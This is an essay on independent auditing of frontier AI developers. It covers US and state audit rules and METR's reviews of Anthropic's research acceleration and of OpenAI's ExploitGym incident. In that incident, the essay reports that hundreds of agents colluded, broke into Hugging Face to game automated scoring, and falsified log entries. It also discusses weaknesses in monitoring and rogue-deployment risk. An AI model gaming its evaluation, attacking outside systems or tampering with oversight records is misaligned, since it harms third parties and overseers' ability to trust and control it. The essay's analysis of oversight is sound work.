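In December 2026 both the White House and California legislators moved towards putting outside auditors in touch with the developers' own evidence.

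*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference that day for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

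| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for work that takes two years. The six companies also had only four weeks to find auditors in a very small field. Each company hires its own auditor, so it can prefer one who asks for less.

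Illinois has made audits compulsory but lets the developer choose the auditor. The auditor must be independent, have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and follow generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one that a federal standards institute issued in 2023.

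California has begun to fill this gap. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures. The other bars anyone who isn't on the registry from offering or carrying out AI audits. These laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one. If the working groups finish before 2028, auditors in Illinois could use their standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors.

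The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped word the Illinois law, compares AI auditors with the large accounting firms. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The collapse suggests that auditors have something to lose, but companies choose and pay their accountants, and the fear of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. Neither the White House pledges nor the main audit duties in Illinois combine the random assignment, central funding and back-checks that researchers used in Gujarat.

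The California bill, AB 1, would change the arrangement more fundamentally. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it as the ASSURE Act on 7 December 2026. It would place third-party auditors inside AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, calls these auditors "embedded evaluators". According to the commentary, AB 1 would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the European figure, treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, and toughen enforcement.

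An evaluator inside the company could see problems that an annual audit would miss. If a developer released a new version every two months, a yearly auditor might not learn of a failure in the first version until the developer had released five more, whereas an embedded evaluator could report the failure before release. She could also see draft assessments and tests left out of system cards. Inquiries have found much of their evidence in such records.

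Working inside a company also has risks. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA there had excellent access, but some reported undue pressure. An evaluator from another organisation would be in a better position, provided that the developer couldn't choose her, dismiss her or decide whether her employer got more work. The bill's detailed rules for embedded evaluators will therefore matter as much as how much access the evaluators have, and legislators can still change those rules.

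AB 1 is only a proposal, but the speaker of the state assembly is a co-author and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor. Legislators will begin work on it in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. They will also consider a bill from Senator Josh Becker that would limit the computing power developers can use for some purposes. Until they pass AB 1 or a similar bill, developers of frontier models will mostly choose and pay their own auditors.

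## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, takes no payment from the developers it reviews. During 2026 it examined confidential evidence at several of them and published its conclusions, along with what it had been unable to check. METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees. But it does use access and computing credits that companies provide, and it can't review a company that refuses it access.

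### Four developers in one pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about what their models could do and how they used and monitored them. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders usually learn much less about models that a company uses only internally.

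METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. They could still redact or anonymise confidential information, and METR told readers about this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently before it had approved any of its confidential information for publication.

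If six companies had joined and two had withdrawn after reading critical drafts, readers would have seen a report on four companies. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms readers would have had no way of knowing if it had.

METR acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Because it needs good relations with developers, it was slow to contest redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. A careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway, but readers can't tell how much METR omitted because the evidence was weak and how much it omitted to avoid offending developers.

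### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, capabilities could grow faster than overseers can examine them. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration, and the company publishes risk reports that discuss the danger.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research in key fields.

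METR's review was substantive. An official who checked only whether Anthropic had assessed the risk and cited evidence would have found nothing wrong. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published reviews of both the original and the anticipated changes. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

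The judgment was closer in Anthropic's next report, in August. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

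METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was, omissions that only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

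METR also measured the acceleration. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

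METR's main public evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the scores had risen between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
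| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including confidential evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, then without AI's contribution it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how closely they track broader abilities.

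### Evidence the public could not see

The public figures are compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling, so the confidential evidence mattered a great deal. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing, but METR conceded that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

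Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would help competitors speed up their own, and faster competitors would add to the risk. But the information would also have helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might therefore have caused disagreement instead of resolving it.

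Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the full assessment without publishing it for competitors to see. Unlike METR, the committee could also compel the company to answer further questions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It did so in its amended S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

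The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic met it either way. The distinction matters more for judging the August report, which could have been right when Anthropic wrote it if only the company's expectations had changed since. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, in which case the public learned about it months late. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had gone further than its review and written that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

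METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. Anthropic had the same data, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose risks. American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so Anthropic had much more to lose from a misleading S-1 than from a misleading risk report. However, that law protects investors, and a company can comply by describing a danger accurately without doing anything to reduce it.

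### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. It ran the models as thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. These agents found one another and began to cooperate, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

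Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

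Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so a monitor would have had evidence to detect. But a monitor only helps if someone acts on its alerts in time, and it has less evidence to work with when a model writes down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does. In a separate three-week test, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting production, but METR has not verified this.

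OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the attack. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first offered two days and a selection of about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

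The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it, whereas early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises. This finding depended on the agents' chains of thought, because a record of their actions alone would have shown the break-in but not the reason for it.

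The investigators had too much evidence to read most of it themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would have needed 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all. The team therefore relied heavily on AI agents to find and summarise the important passages. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and they tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

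The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because agents had inserted false entries into about 7% of them. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out less obvious ones. Unlike a flight recorder, which doesn't alter its own data, a capable agent may be able to tamper with the records that overseers later rely on. METR has since argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

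OpenAI also had considerable control over the scope and the final text. It chose the dates, agreed seven questions with the investigators and could redact anything non-public. It allowed them to quote no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning. The investigators could not test the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and several important subjects were out of scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
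- how far the agents had compromised its systems
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate

The investigation therefore does not independently support OpenAI's claim about what its monitoring would have caught. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before the investigation that researchers should also trace the causes of such behaviour and assess the developer's remedies, and had acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. The company says it has since strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of models during tests. METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September.

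### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for sharing evidence with a few outsiders instead of publishing it, because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and believes they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

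Sharing secrets with more people also creates more opportunities to steal them. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably want proof of good security before sharing its most valuable information.

In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators' conclusions can replace published evidence. Financial auditors can rely on settled standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on a benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing", and that the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on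 opaque judgement.

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration supports Cotra's view. METR reached its estimate by weighing evidence that could be read in several ways, so other experts might have reached a different one. Keeping that evidence secret is therefore a much larger problem than keeping the inputs to a routine test secret. Secrecy is easier to justify for details of how to carry out a cyberattack, because publishing them could directly cause harm and other experts can assess the danger without their being made public. A sensible compromise would be to give the commercially sensitive evidence to several competing teams and publish their disagreements.

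### What an invited reviewer can do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

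Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what METR can achieve without it. METR rejected Anthropic's evidence in one review, disputed its public wording in another and told readers how much the company had redacted. An evaluator that merely wanted to please Anthropic would have done none of these things. In Bovens's terms, METR could ask questions and pass judgement, and its judgement on the acceleration of research could address the substance. But Anthropic answered by choice, wrote the threshold itself and decided when it had met it, and METR could impose no consequence beyond publishing its opinion.

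Partway through METR's assessment of its research, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows what the check would have found. METR disclosed the change but, unlike a bank supervisor, could not insist on continuing.

METR also has to consider whether companies will invite it back, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In the Hugging Face investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. It admitted that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, but a reviewer with a legal right of entry would not have to make such allowances.

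Reviews by invitation also cannot show how common a problem is. Suppose three of ten developers have dangerously weak safeguards, and only one of those three invites reviewers in, while six of the other seven do. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would find weak safeguards at one of the seven companies they visited, about half the true rate, and the two worst companies might be among those they never visited.

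The same bias can affect which questions reviewers study within a single company. METR could explain in detail why 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but under its agreement with OpenAI, it could not investigate whether the company's new safeguards would prevent a similar attack.
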